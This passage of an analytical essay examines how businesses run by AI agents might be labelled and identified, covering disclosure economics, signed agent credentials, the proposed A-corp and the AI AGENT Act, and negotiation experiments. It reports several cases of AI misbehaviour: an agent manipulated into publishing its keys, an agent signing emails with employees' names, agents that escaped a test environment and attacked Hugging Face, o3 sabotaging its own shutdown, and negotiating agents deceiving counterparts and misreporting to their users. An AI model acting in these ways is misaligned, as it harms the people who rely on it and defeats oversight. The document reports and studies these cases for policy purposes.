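The worst failure began when the team introduced Cass to a software engineer called George, who was really Fry using another telephone number, and told Cass to share nothing sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could get it back only by disclosing everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. A customer who had given such a shop her card number could do nothing about such a leak afterwards. If she had known beforehand that an agent ran the shop, she could have used a single-use card number or paid through a service that hides the number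 from the seller.

In September 2026 the staff of the news site Futurism were receiving emails from AI agents asking for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen in six weeks. The agents were on a network called iLands, and they disclosed in the subject line that an AI agent had written the email. Some offered to write articles. One, "Yun", whose profile picture looked like a child, was trying to earn its first $20. Yun wrote that its computing budget shrank with every action, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic".

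These agents met any reasonable standard of bot disclosure, and the disclosure was useful because recipients could delete the email after reading only the subject line, or filter for the words "AI agent". But being an AI was also part of the appeal for money, as it was in Cass's email to the editor. Readers who feel sorry for Yun need to know who receives the $20 and what happens if they don't send it, and the AI label covers neither.

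### What a label is worth to one supplier

A hypothetical example shows when labelling AI-run buyers can save a supplier money. Suppose she sells ovens on credit for $10,000 each, earning $800 if the buyer pays and losing the oven's $9,200 cost if the buyer doesn't. Human-run buyers fail to pay 2% of the time and AI-run buyers 6%. For $50, she can phone a person at the buyer to confirm the order. The call halves the risk with an AI-run buyer, because the person can cancel an order the agent should not have placed, but doesn't change it with a human-run buyer, where a person has already approved the order.

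Her expected profit, meaning her average over many such orders, is:

- human-run buyer, no call: 98% of $800 minus 2% of $9,200, which is $600;
- human-run buyer, with a call: $600 minus $50, which is $550;
- AI-run buyer, no call: 94% of $800 minus 6% of $9,200, which is $200;
- AI-run buyer, with a call: 97% of $800 minus 3% of $9,200 minus $50, which is $450.

A call therefore adds $250 to an AI-run order and takes $50 from a human-run one. Without a label she cannot tell them apart, so she has to call everyone or no one. With a label she calls only the AI-run buyers. Her average profit per order depends on how common they are:

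| Share of buyers that are AI-run | Call no one | Call everyone | Call only labelled buyers | Value of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $560 | $540 | $585 | $25 |
| One in six | $533 | $533 | $575 | $42 |
| 50% | $400 | $500 | $525 | $25 |
| 90% | $240 | $460 | $465 | $5 |

When 10% of buyers are AI-run, calling everyone would cost her $20 more per order than calling no one, and the label is worth $25. Once more than one buyer in six is AI-run, she does better to call everyone if there is no label. The label then only saves her the calls to human-run buyers, so its value falls as those buyers become rarer. A duty to label would therefore be most valuable while AI-run businesses are fairly uncommon but not rare.

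The label is valuable because it tells her where a particular precaution works, and it would be even if AI-run buyers were no worse at paying than others. If they also defaulted only 2% of the time, and a call still halved that, calling them would add $50 to each of their orders. If a call instead halved the risk for every buyer, she would call them all and the label would be worthless, even if AI-run buyers defaulted 6% of the time.

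She could also react badly to being told. If she refused every AI-run buyer, her average would fall to $540, $20 less than if nobody had told her, because she still makes money on these buyers even though they are riskier. If she calls and reaches another AI agent instead of a person, the call may not reduce the risk, and she would have spent $50 for nothing.

The size of the order also matters. Halving a 6% risk saves 3% of the price on average, so a $50 call is worth making only on orders above about $1,667. A miller selling £200 of flour would not make the call and would need a cheaper precaution, such as taking a card payment. Someone buying a loaf of bread has too little to lose to justify a call.

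### A label tells manipulators whom to try

A label that informs suppliers can also help con artists choose their targets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a con artist has time to send forged documents to 100 businesses. The forgeries fool 20% of AI-run businesses and 1% of human-run ones. If a tenth of businesses are AI-run and he cannot tell which, he will fool about three. If every AI-run business carries a label, he can send all 100 forgeries to AI-run businesses and fool 20.

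The owners of those businesses lose first, but their creditors may lose next. In the oven example, suppose the label attracts so many con artists that AI-run buyers fail to pay more often. If AI-run buyers are 10% of all buyers, the supplier still gains from the label as long as their rate of non-payment, before any call, stays below 11%. Above that, she would be better off without the label.

The office trials suggest that people will try to trick the agents. Andon Labs' report describes several attempts on most days at every site. Some people copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell them MacBooks for $5 each, but a person still had to approve the purchase, so no order went out. These customers worked mostly at technology companies, however, and the lab welcomed their attempts as free testing. Anthropic noticed that its own staff eventually lost interest, but a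 criminal making money from the trick has more reason to continue.

Secrecy would not protect AI-run businesses for long, though. A con artist can test whether AI runs a business by sending it one odd request, and if he uses agents of his own, he can try every business. The label then adds little to the danger, though it adds more where each attempt takes a person's time, as the one with the forged board minutes probably did.

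The risk also depends on who receives the label. A public register lets anyone download a list of targets, while a statement to a supplier about to give credit reaches someone who can use the information. A con artist could pose as a supplier to get the statement, but would have to do this one business at a time. Owners can reduce the risk further by requiring a person to approve large discounts or changes of bank details, which would have protected the newsroom's machine whether or not the journalists knew an AI ran it.

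### Evidence from other disclosure laws

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that people read every label and know what to do about it, as the supplier in the example does. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures, in fields from mortgages to medicine, although such rules rarely achieve their purpose. A rule works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, businesses present them clearly, and people notice, read, understand and use them. Each new notice also competes with existing ones for attention.

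A short label disclosing AI management avoids some of these difficulties because it takes a second to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are sceptical of simplification too, because a shorter form does not make a complicated decision simple. Their objection is fair for a label such as "AI agents run this business", since the reader still has to work out what might go wrong. It is weaker for a business that has already decided how to respond. The oven supplier could set her order system to hold every labelled order until someone has made the call, so nobody would have to notice the label. Consumers rarely have such a system, so the objection is stronger for them.

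Disclosure can also change how the discloser behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and estimated its value with help from advisers who could inspect it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When advisers in the second group had to disclose how they were paid, they gave even more inflated advice. Participants allowed for the bias, but not enough, and earned less than those who had not been told.

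Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made the advisers feel freer to exaggerate, partly because they had given fair warning. A bakery that prints "AI agents place our orders" on its paperwork might likewise feel entitled to leave the miller with the cost of a mistaken order. A law could prevent this by stating that the notice never reduces the bakery's liability.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on whether the discloser can remove the problem. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they had nothing to disclose. An owner can have a person review large orders and then say so. However, an owner could lie about the review, whereas the advisers could not lie about their conflicts.

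The best-known evidence that disclosure reduces harm comes from restaurant hygiene grades, but the reported fall in illness did not hold up when researchers re-examined it with more data. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho and colleagues, reports that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and that nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall in illness afterwards.

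A before-and-after comparison of AI-run businesses could go wrong in the same way, especially when models improve every few months. The office vending trials can't measure the effect of a warning either, because everyone who used the machines knew that an AI ran them. A large wholesaler could measure it by showing her sales staff the label on a random half of the orders from AI-run buyers, then comparing unpaid bills between the two halves. If the label cut non-payment from 6% to 3%, she would need roughly 750 orders in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the twelve sales that the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial made in total.

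## What an agent's credentials prove

A supplier's order system can hold every order from AI-run buyers only if something in each order reliably identifies them. A line of text isn't reliable, because the buyer can leave it out or lie. An agent credential is signed data that an AI agent can use to prove facts about itself, such as who operates it and what it is allowed to do. Web companies, card networks and standards groups have designed several kinds, mostly to help shops tell customers' agents from fraudsters'. These credentials can prove a lot about who sent a message, but very little about who makes the decisions at the business behind it.

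### Keys, signatures and issuers

Software proves its identity with two numbers, called keys, that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the private key to create a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message.

RSA, a signature method from the 1970s, also works with very small numbers. Suppose the bakery's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and its agent wants to order 5 sacks of flour.

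- The agent raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. It sends the order, 5, with the signature, 14.
- The miller raises 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. That matches the order.
- If someone changes the order to 6 on the way, her calculation still gives 5, so she knows that the order and the signature do not belong together.

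With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real keys have hundreds of digits, and no published method can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. Newer signature methods use different arithmetic, but they still use the private key to sign and the public key to check the signature.

The signature shows that someone with the private key signed the order, but not whose key it is. The bakery can publish its public key on its website, which links the key to whoever controls that site. Or a third party, the issuer, can sign a statement, called an attestation, that the key belongs to Hill Street Bakery Ltd. The miller then has to trust the issuer, but only on the points the issuer checked. For example, a bank that confirms the company's name has not checked who orders its flour.

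### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for agents that visit websites, as the bakery's agent would to read the mill's price list. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version.

1. Before the visit, the agent's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a standard place on its own website.
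2. The agent writes an ordinary request for the page and adds three lines. The first gives the web address of the public key. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times when the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. The third contains the signature.
3. The mill's server fetches the keys from that address, unless it has a saved copy, and picks the one that matches the fingerprint.
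4. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. The signature in the draft's sample request lasts about three hours, and the recommended maximum is 24.
5. If everything matches, the mill can use the address as a name for the visitor. It can admit the agent, limit how many pages it reads in an hour, or block it.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster could register an address that looks like the bakery's, publish his own key there and pass every check.

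The signature may not cover the contents of the order. The draft requires the agent to sign either the name of the mill's website or the full address of the page, along with the location of the agent's own key. If the agent signs the website's name rather than the page's full address, anyone who copies its request for the price list could attach the same signature to an order for 400 sacks until the signature expires. The agent can prevent this by also signing a short code calculated from the contents of the order. The draft leaves this optional because most automated visitors only fetch pages, and the extra step would slow down agents that send large files.

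The mill learns nothing from a missing signature, since most web requests have none. The visitor could be a person, an agent whose operator never set up a key, or an agent that is avoiding recognition. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to stop this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

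### Visa's approved agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature but adds an issuer. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents it as a way for merchants to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents". According to VentureBeat, an approved agent visiting a shop indicates whether it intends to browse or buy and whether its customer already has an account there, and it can also send payment details. The shop, or a company that handles its web traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

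Visa's rules for the signature are stricter in that they require a nonce, a value the agent uses only once, so that a shop can reject a copied request, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains. The signature in its sample request also covers the particular page and expires after an hour. A label in the signature separates agents that only browse from those that intend to pay, according to Eco.

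If the bakery's agent buys flour this way, the miller learns that Visa has approved the agent and that it is shopping for a cardholder, but not whether anyone at the bakery chose the flour. That matters little when she is paid by card, but the credential doesn't help her decide whether to give the bakery thirty days' credit.

Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that Visa's first specifications apply only to its own network, though the company plans to align them with wider standards. American Express will also use Web Bot Auth, according to Digital Transactions, and Cloudflare expects agents built with its toolkit to be able to shop at millions of merchants. That figure measures how many merchants an agent could shop at, not how many sales agents make with these credentials.

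### What other schemes attest

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 to let agents from different companies find and talk to each other. Each agent publishes a card that lists its name, provider and skills, and a version released that July let the provider sign the card. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the provider signed it, but not that the provider's claims are true. If a provider falsely claimed "human-supervised purchasing" on its card, the signature would still be valid.

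Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, concentrates on authority. A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. A customer who will be away signs an instruction in advance, such as "buy ten sacks if the price falls below £20". Another mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. This comes closer to showing management status than anything else in these schemes, because it separates purchases that a person confirmed from those an agent completed alone. But it covers only one purchase and is mainly for the companies that process the payment.

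Mastercard's Agent Pay, also from 2025, replaces the card number with a token linked to a registered agent and to the cardholder's permission.

Verifiable legal entity identifiers (vLEIs) are the strongest proof of which company is answerable. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company, used worldwide in financial records. To make it verifiable, an approved issuer checks the company and signs a credential for it. People in named roles, such as directors, can hold credentials too. A miller with an order signed under the bakery's vLEI would know which company to sue. A director's credential would show that he holds the post, but not that he has seen the order.

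ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an entry in a public registry, which links to a file in which the owner describes the agent. Separate registries hold user feedback and the results of outside checks. An auditor could in principle record information about management there, but the proposal does not define what information.

| Scheme | Control of a key | Operator | Principal | Authority granted | Management status |
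|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Only a web address | No | No | No |
| Visa's protocol | Yes | Approved by Visa | Cardholder, through the agent | To browse or pay | No |
| Agent2Agent signed card | Yes | As the provider describes itself | No | No | No |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Yes | Partly | The customer who signed | Yes, for a purchase | Only whether the customer was present |
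| Mastercard Agent Pay | Through a token | Registered with Mastercard | Cardholder | To pay | No |
| vLEI | Yes | No | Yes, the company | A person's role | No |
| ERC-8004 | Yes | Only a blockchain account | No | No | No |

None of these schemes, in the versions described here, proves whether people or AI agents run a business. Most of their designers were trying to stop impersonation and payment fraud, which doesn't require knowing who at the bakery decided to buy flour.

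### Stolen keys and borrowed logins

Anyone who copies an agent's private key can sign as that agent. This is a realistic danger, since Cass, the mug-selling agent, published its own access keys. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator can delete a stolen key from its website, but other sites may keep using their saved copies. The draft's sample key list lets them keep a copy for a day, and the operator can't warn them sooner. In Visa's protocol, according to Legal Context Protocol, the agent signs the request, the customer data and the payment data with the same private key. A thief who got that key could forge all three signatures, but would still need working payment details.

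An agent can also use a person's credential. If the bakery's owner gives an agent his password for the mill's website, or lets it control his browser, the mill sees the owner logging in, and every check succeeds because the credential is real. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, did something similar when it signed emails with employees' names. Shared logins especially weaken claims that a human signed off, because an agent with the manager's login can approve its own orders.

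The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argued in an October 2025 paper that agents should act under their own delegated authority instead of logging in as the user. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. Separate logins would at least let an honest bakery show which actions its agent took, but a dishonest owner could still give the agent his password.

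### Privacy and gatekeeping

An agent that signs its requests gives up its anonymity. The mill could see that the bakery's agent checks flour prices every morning and buys when they fall, and could then raise its prices. Meunier and Major recommend that a key represent a company or a role, never an individual, so that websites cannot use it to track a person. Signing also leaks information about the websites, because whoever hosts the public key can see which of them have fetched it.

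Anyone with a website can publish a Web Bot Auth key without asking permission, so the signature proves little. Visa's approval proves more, but it gives a payment company power over which agents shops will trust. If Visa turned down the bakery's agent, merchants that rely on Visa's registry might treat the agent like a malicious bot. Visa has good reason to exclude fraudsters, but it also has a commercial interest in how agents pay, so a small agent developer would want Visa to publish its criteria and provide a right to appeal.

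### Thin and thick identity

Even a perfect credential does not settle exactly what it identifies. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (March 2026) distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person responsible. Thick identity distinguishes lasting AI agents from one another, each with its own fairly stable goals.

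An attack in July 2026 illustrates the difference. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. OpenAI's report settled the question of thin identity, but it is much harder to decide whether the attackers were 700 agents, one agent in 700 copies, or several groups with different goals.

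Arbel and colleagues think the law will need an answer because holding people responsible is not enough. An owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken every reasonable precaution and still failed to predict what the agent would do. When an employee commits a crime, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer. Arbel and colleagues want the law to act on AI agents directly too, by taking away money or permissions the agents need for their goals.

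A penalty only works if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister won't change her behaviour. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. It is hard to tell which case applies to AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", and models that resisted shutdown did so more when told that no other copy existed.

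The legal scholar Jack Balkin disagrees, arguing that the law only has to divide rights and duties among human beings. This is nearly right for a miller with an unpaid bill, because she wants money from the company and doesn't care how many agents placed the order. Thick identity matters more to her when she relies on a customer's record. Web Bot Auth lets the bakery replace its keys and keep its address, so her system will recognise it as a returning customer. But the address would look the same even if the bakery had replaced the AI model, its instructions and the person who supervised it, just as a company's credit file looks the same after the company changes hands.

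### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. People would own it and AI agents would run it, as in Delaware's proposed AIC, but digital keys would determine what counts as an act of the company. An AI manager would hold a master key and could issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent read suppliers' prices, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A public registry would record the company's owners and public keys, and could also list what each agent may do.

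Suppose the registry allows a bakery's purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on flour until the end of the year. The mill's software could check the agent's signature and limit in a fraction of a second, and would reject an order for $12,000. This would help the miller, who today may have to argue about what the owner privately told the agent. An order signed within the limits would bind the A-corp even if the agent had misused its token.

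Registration would also come close to proving that AI manages a company, since owners would choose the form for that purpose. But a person could still keep the master key and make the decisions. As with a voluntary mark in a company's name, the lack of registration would not show that a person runs the company.

Arbel and colleagues favour an eventual law requiring agents that take economically significant actions to present A-corp credentials, and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. They expect many suppliers to insist on credentials without such a law, but not enough of them. Some people harmed by an agent, such as someone hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with it. Some agents will present false credentials, and in some deals both buyer and seller will prefer secrecy. Others will avoid checking so that nobody can blame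 them for what they would have found.

The argument for thick identity is more speculative. Any agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and an A-corp would hold both. Its AI manager would therefore share the master key only with agents it trusted to share its goals. If the manager misjudged them, the A-corp would lose its assets and fail. The surviving A-corps would be those whose agents had the same goals, and the law could treat each one as a single agent that responds to fines and lawsuits.

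Cass's behavior counts against this theory, because it gave its keys to someone it had orders not to trust. Better models may guard their keys more carefully. But if careless A-corps disappear by going bankrupt, their suppliers lose money. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability by default, though a court could hold the owners liable if, for example, they had given the A-corp too little capital.

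The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. He also fears that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of selling to Americans or renting computing power. They also address the worry that an AI might behave well until it had enough resources to do harm. They argue that a court can see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, while an agent outside the system would gather resources less visibly. This answer is weaker if the harm comes before anyone thinks of going to court.

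They are less clear about privacy. They compare the credential to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that the card is valid while only the bank knows who holds it. But they also want owners' names disclosed and every change of ownership publicly recorded. If anyone can search those records, the miller can quickly find out the owner's name, which helps with recourse but removes the privacy a credit card gives its holder.

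### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a different sort of registry, for agents that act for consumers. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would require large online platforms to admit outside agents on fair terms. Firms that provide those agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

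The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The FTC could let agent providers register by vouching for themselves, and would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration or leave that to an approved certifier. Agents would have to follow their users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm to those users and keep real-time records. A provider whose agents broke these duties could lose its registration. NIST would identify or write standards for proving an agent's identity and registration, and for limiting and quickly cancelling its authority.

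A marketplace would learn from this that an agent's provider had registered and that a user had authorised the agent. A mill would learn nothing about a bakery that emailed it an order, because the mill is not a large platform and the registry lists providers of agents, not businesses run by agents. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user and who bears the loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. The bill provides for agents to enter platforms through a separate interface but does not cover agents that control a person's browser and so appear to be that person.

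Under the draft, a platform that turned an agent away on security or privacy grounds would have to explain why, give the provider time to fix the problem and report the refusal to the FTC, which could overrule it. These requirements may not apply to a refusal by Visa, because the draft covers consumer-facing services and a card network deals mainly with banks and merchants.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the records would be reliable. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she writes that developers cannot yet dependably account for what an agent did and why, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. She also thinks the registry relies on the FTC being more independent than it now is, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can dismiss the commissioners.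 A politically directed FTC might use registration to help some providers and punish others.

### A credential for management status

Adding a field for management status to an existing credential would be easy. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which an agent's operator describes the agent's identity and purpose, and a registry of the fields the card can contain. But if the bakery filled in the field itself, the miller would have no more reason to believe it than to believe a sentence on the bakery's website.

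A useful credential would need to be more specific than "AI-run". A miller could act on a statement such as "an AI agent places orders under £500 without review, and a person reads larger orders before they go out".

The credential would also need an issuer able to check that statement, such as an auditor with access to tamper-proof logs. The auditor could find out how many of the larger orders a human reviewer opened, how long each stayed open and how many the reviewer refused. If the reviewer had approved all 200 orders in a quarter, usually within four seconds, the auditor should not sign.

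The bakery would probably pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Warner's June draft partly addresses this problem for its own certifiers. It would bar them from getting most of their revenue from any single agent provider or large platform. A similar rule would make auditors less dependent on one big client, though a firm with hundreds of small clients might still become known for easy approvals.

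The credential would have to expire, and the issuer would need a way to cancel it early, because an owner can dismiss the human reviewer in an afternoon. If the auditor visits every ninety days and the reviewer leaves the day after a visit, the miller could rely on a false statement for almost three months. At £300 a visit, quarterly audits would cost the bakery £1,200 a year and monthly ones £3,600, which is hard to justify for a few hundred pounds of credit. Early cancellation is cheaper, but it depends on someone telling the auditor, and the owner has little reason to tell them.

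The bakery could avoid most of this by having a person sign each large order with a second key, kept on a device that the agent cannot use. Web Bot Auth already allows more than one signature on a request. Meunier and Major caution that an additional signature does not by itself mean approval, so the bakery and the mill would have to agree on what it means. An issuer would still have to confirm once that the key belonged to the bakery's purchasing manager. But the miller would not need an auditor to tell her when the arrangement changed, because large orders would start to arrive without the second signature. The manager might still sign orders without reading them, or leave the device where the agent's software can reach it.

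## How AI agents should check and act on who runs the other side

If the mill has its own agent to handle sales, that agent will have to decide what to do when a large order arrives without the manager's signature. An agent can look up a company, check a key and compare an order with the bakery's last fifty in seconds, so it can take precautions that wouldn't be worth a person's time on a £200 order. It can also read every notice it receives, however repetitive. But it still needs a reason to treat an order differently because of who decided to place it.

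### What a person on the other side changes

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a bakery is safer for a sales agent to deal with if a person there follows what the buying agent is doing. In the study, pairs of AI agents negotiated over, for example, the price of a used car, an engineer's hourly rate or the division of $100. The study used seven games and eight models, and the same model always played both sides. In one condition, each agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In the other, one agent had a user, played by a language model, whom it could consult in private and who had to consent to the final deal.

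Across 11,200 runs, the side with a user earned 13.7% more on average than it did without one. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% in a game of dividing $100, where it came out of the other side's share. There was no gain in two games that depended on finding good swaps between several kinds of goods. Agents with a user made smaller concessions and more often presented a preference as a fixed limit. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable".

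The agents also behaved worse. The share of runs in which an agent gave the other side false information, invented a reason to hurry or offered terms outside the deal rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of runs, the agent misled or pressured its own user, mostly by misreporting the negotiation. This misconduct did not raise the agent's payout. When the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain in payout disappeared, but agents still misled or pressured that user in 8.6% of runs and the other side in 3.7%.

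So the mill's agent should expect firmer bargaining and, if anything, slightly less reliable statements when a person is present. But the choice of model mattered more. With a user present, the rate of misconduct towards the other side ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 12.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Real people might affect agents differently from simulated ones, and the experiment did not test what happens when the other side learns that a user is there.

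The misreporting matters most to a supplier because a person who approves an order may be approving a false account of it. In one run, an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". When the mill needs a person's approval, its agent should send the terms directly to that person rather than accept the buying agent's word that "my manager has agreed".

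### Telling an agent that it faces another AI

Other experiments changed only what an agent believed about the other side. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the "beauty contest" described earlier, with numbers up to 100, in which perfect reasoners all pick 0. The description of the opponents clearly affected 21 of the models, whose typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but the models need only expect machines to reason more rigorously than people.

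Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, people gave worse terms to players labelled as AI, and agents seem able to do something similar to each other. If so, an agent has something to gain by passing as a person even when it is dealing with another agent.

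Telling an agent who it faces can make it more or less cooperative, depending on its instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models choose how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot in each of 20 rounds. They told some models that they faced "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they faced themselves. When both players had instructions to favour the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was facing itself. When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed 3 points more. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, most of the differences shrank to less than a point.

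These are toy games, and some of the models are old. Still, the mill's owner cannot predict from them which way a label will shift her agent's behavior, and the next model update could reverse the effect. She should write down how the agent must respond to management status rather than rely on the model's default behavior.

### Company, authority and recourse before management

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) suggests what the agent should check first. It simulates the kind of market described earlier, in which customers cannot judge whether they need an expensive treatment or a cheap one. This time OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both the experts and the customers, and every agent knew that all the others were AI.

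In one-round markets with no rules, experts with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and customers stayed away from them. When a rule required experts to cure the problem, every customer came. Letting customers verify which treatment they got worked only with some experts, and those with no stated objective kept cheating.

Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew customers back and the cheating continued. Reputation had inconsistent effects. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds raised customers' total earnings from $103 to $184 per market when the experts had no stated objective. When the experts were instructed to maximise their own profit, it lowered customers' earnings from $160 to $55, about half of what they would have earned by staying out of the market.

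A rule about who bears the loss protected people in these markets. They all knew they were dealing with AI, but that knowledge protected nobody. However, the simulation enforced the rule perfectly, because the software gave experts no way to leave a problem unsolved. A real supplier with an unpaid bill has to collect the money, so her agent should look for recourse she can use in practice.

This suggests an order of questions for the mill's agent:

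1. Which company is this? The agent matches the name and number to the public register and the signature to the company. If they do not match, it stops.
2. Can the sender commit the company to this order? The agent looks for signed authority that covers it, or asks the company through contact details that it found independently.
3. What could the mill recover if the deal went wrong? Card payment, a deposit, insurance and a reachable person all count. So does escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the money until the goods arrive.
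4. Who decides? The agent asks only if the answer could still change the terms.

The later answers depend on the earlier ones. "A person approves every order at Hill Street Bakery" is no use to the mill if someone else sent the message. The early checks are also quicker, since a register search takes seconds while finding out who makes the decisions may take a telephone call or an audit. If the bakery pays by card before delivery, the mill risks little, so its agent can skip the last question and spare the bakery a possible machine penalty.

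No recourse is adequate for some losses, such as a deleted database or a funeral programme that arrives too late. The third question then has a poor answer, and the main thing to find out is who decides.

The question about authority needs careful wording because an honest answer can weaken the bargaining position of the side that gives it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured this effect with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 negotiations in which an agent acts for a person against a scripted opponent. A careful agent that followed fixed rules captured 70% of the available gain on average. When it added one sentence revealing the worst terms its user would accept, it captured none, because the opponent offered exactly those terms and held to them.

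Suppose the bakery would pay up to £21 for a sack of flour and the lowest price it could get is £16. If it captures 70% of that £5 difference, it pays £17.50 a sack. If its agent reveals the £21 limit to such an opponent, the bakery pays £21, which adds £700 to an order of 200 sacks.

This is close to a worst case, because real agents are often less ruthless than the script. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found across five models that the party with less information benefited from its ignorance, the opposite of what game theory predicts. But it also found that training one small model to bargain better made that model deceptive. The cost Liu measured comes from revealing a price limit, and saying "an AI agent placed this order" doesn't reveal one. The mill's agent can avoid the problem by asking "Can you commit the bakery to £3,500?" instead of "How much can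 you spend?"

An AI agent should ask again just before the deal closes. In some of Liu's negotiations, the user tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that models then reached met the old limit but not the new one.

### Matching the response to the answer

By the time the mill's agent asks who decides, it knows how much the mill could lose. The remaining choices are fairly simple:

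| What the agent has established | Response |
|---|---|
| A person with authority has confirmed these terms | The mill's usual terms for such a company |
| An agent decides, and its signed authority covers the order | Usual terms up to a credit cap; written confirmation from a person above it |
| The bakery gives no answer | A lower cap for new customers; escrow or payment on delivery for the rest |
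| The bakery claims that a person decides, but the mill cannot check | The same as no answer |
| The bakery has made a false claim | Stop, and let a person at the mill choose between payment in advance and refusal |

An AI agent should treat an unverified claim of human management the same way as silence, because any business can easily make that claim, true or not. An unverified admission that an AI agent makes the decisions is easier to believe, since it rarely helps the business making it. Even so, if a bakery admits this to a mill that sells it flour on credit, the mill should respond with a precaution that an honest bakery can easily meet, such as a request for confirmation. Refusing credit would teach bakeries to hide their agents.

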